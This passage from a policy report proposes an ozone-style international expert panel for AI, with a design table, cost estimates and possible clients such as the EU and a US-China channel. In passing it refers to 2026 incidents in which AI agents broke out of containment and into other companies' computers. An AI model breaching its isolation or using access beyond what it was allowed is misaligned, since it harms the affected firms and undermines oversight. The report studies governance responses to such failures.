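The governments that negotiated over CFCs disagreed about the cost of protecting the ozone layer, but none wanted more ultraviolet radiation. With AI, people also disagree about which outcomes are harmful, which are likely and which deserve attention first. The proposed superintelligence agreement notes that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, but that opinions differ.

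When an assessment takes on a disputed subject as a whole, governments may reject it, as happened in agriculture. Velasco and colleagues describe an international assessment of agricultural science and technology by more than 400 experts from 2005 to 2008. Its reports favoured ecological methods and criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final assessment despite the number of experts involved, because they objected to the direction of the findings.

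A panel with a narrower subject might avoid the disagreement over existential risk. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the scientists' letter that followed the 2026 breaches. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. The signatories also called some of the incidents a lapse in standard cybersecurity practice. The two sides disagree about what the breaches mean for the future, but both can agree that an AI agent should not break into another company's computers.

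A panel could therefore assess failures of containment without first settling whether AI might end humanity. But this narrower scope would leave out much of what other people worry about, including jobs, bias and the concentration of power, which governments in poorer countries may care about more. The UN AI Panel already covers these issues, so a narrower body would not need to.

People may also agree on the harm but disagree on who should deal with it. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", even though his administration considers new models risky enough to test before allies see them.

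### A sketch of an ozone-type AI panel

The design below is original to this report. It borrows features from the ozone system and changes those that would be too slow for AI.

| Feature | Ozone system | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The Parties | A named regulator or group of governments that agrees in advance to discuss each reply on a set date |
| Questions | Broad list every four years; specific questions in between | Up to four narrow questions a year; the panel may add its own |
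| Time for a reply | Ten months for TEAP's final reply on CFC-11 | Ten weeks, with evidence accepted until four weeks before publication |
| Science panel | Hundreds of authors and reviewers | 15 to 20 experts, none employed by an AI developer |
| Technical options | TEAP and its committees | A separate panel of about 20 engineers, including some from developers |
| Final text | The scientists | The experts; governments may comment in writing |
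| Evidence | Air samples, industry data and published research | Published research, tests and incident records, with a public list of refused requests |

At the four-month doubling rate, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.5 during the ten weeks of work and 1.2 after the evidence deadline. Small expert groups can work quickly in other fields. Velasco and colleagues cite a UN group on marine pollution, whose 15 to 20 experts meet at short notice about new threats such as ocean plastics. Its advice must then pass through several agencies, which is why the sketch gives each reply a single client and a date.

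A suitable question might be "Which methods of isolating AI agents have failed during cybersecurity tests in the past year, and what would better ones cost?" The science panel would establish what went wrong and how serious it was. The engineers would estimate the price of each alternative and how much it would slow testing. The client would decide whether the extra safety was worth the money and the delay.

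Keeping the two panels separate matters because employees of AI companies know the most about costs and have an interest in exaggerating them. The engineers could comment on the scientists' draft but not change it. TEAP's experience suggests including people who would gain from stricter rules, such as staff of firms that sell secure testing environments. Members would declare their interests and stay out of questions about their own employers' products.

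The list of refused requests is meant to make up for some of the missing access. If a company or government would not let the panel test a model or see its logs, the panel would name it in the reply and report the refusal. This would not produce the evidence, but it would stop readers from mistaking a lack of data for a lack of danger. Security agencies may have good reasons to refuse, which the panel could also print. For sensitive details, it could follow the tiered system that Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured, with general findings for the public and specifics for a few trusted technical bodies.

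The experts' time would be fairly cheap. If 40 people gave a quarter of their working time for ten weeks, one reply would take 100 person-weeks, or about two person-years. At $150,000 per person-year, four replies a year would cost roughly $1.2 million. This estimate excludes testing the models, which could cost far more.

The design's main weakness is that the client could avoid awkward questions. When the Parties discussed HFC-23, some delegations got a reference to eastern China removed from the request. The panel's right to raise its own subjects would help, but a client can more easily ignore an answer it didn't ask for. Fast replies would also contain more mistakes. The panel would have to publish corrections and reopen a question when the evidence changed, for instance after a new kind of attack, without waiting for its next deadline.

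### Who could be the client?

The European Union is the most practical candidate because it already has binding rules. Scholefield and colleagues note that its AI Act lets officials at the EU's AI Office revise the compute threshold, much as the Parties can adjust a limit without a new treaty. Under the Act, the European Commission can request access to general-purpose models and fine their developers. The Act also requires a general review by August 2029 and every four years after that, the same interval as the ozone assessments.

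The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. An arrangement like the ozone panels could build on this by giving the panel questions with deadlines and adding a separate group on technical options. One good question would be what counts as "state of the art" risk modelling. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use it but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define it.

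The EU has two disadvantages. It speaks for 27 countries and has few leading developers of its own, so it would mostly be regulating American and Chinese companies. It may also see no need for more advice. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

The United States and China have the most power over AI, since their companies develop almost all the leading models. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A small joint panel could establish the facts of an incident for both governments. But neither would want the other's experts inside its companies, and a panel that reported only in private could not build the public trust that the ozone scientists have. The two countries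 could start by asking the panel to compare testing practices, which would require them to share fewer secrets.

The 22 countries that called in September for exploring a new institution are another possibility. Only about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol on its first day, so the group is not too small. But those first signatories included the United States and other major CFC producers, and they had agreed on limits. The 22 countries have only agreed to look into creating an institution, so a panel would have no rules to inform until they agreed on some. They could still commission a trial reply cheaply and commit themselves to answering it.

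The October letter's signatories want an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which they say should eventually be public. That body would be more like a regulator than an assessment panel, but it could make a good client for one. It would give the panel's experts incident data from many companies and a set of standards to adjust. But governments have not agreed to create it. If Bengio, who supports the proposal, led the panel advising the new body, critics could say that he had campaigned for the institution whose standards he was assessing.

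Britain may offer a different route. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make this the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, but its decisions are not legally binding and Trump opposes global rules. Narrow membership is a further problem. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), by Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, contrasts a G7 meeting of leaders and technology executives with the UN panel's broader membership. Countries outside the G20 could raise the same objection to a G20 client, though it could reduce the problem by letting them submit questions.
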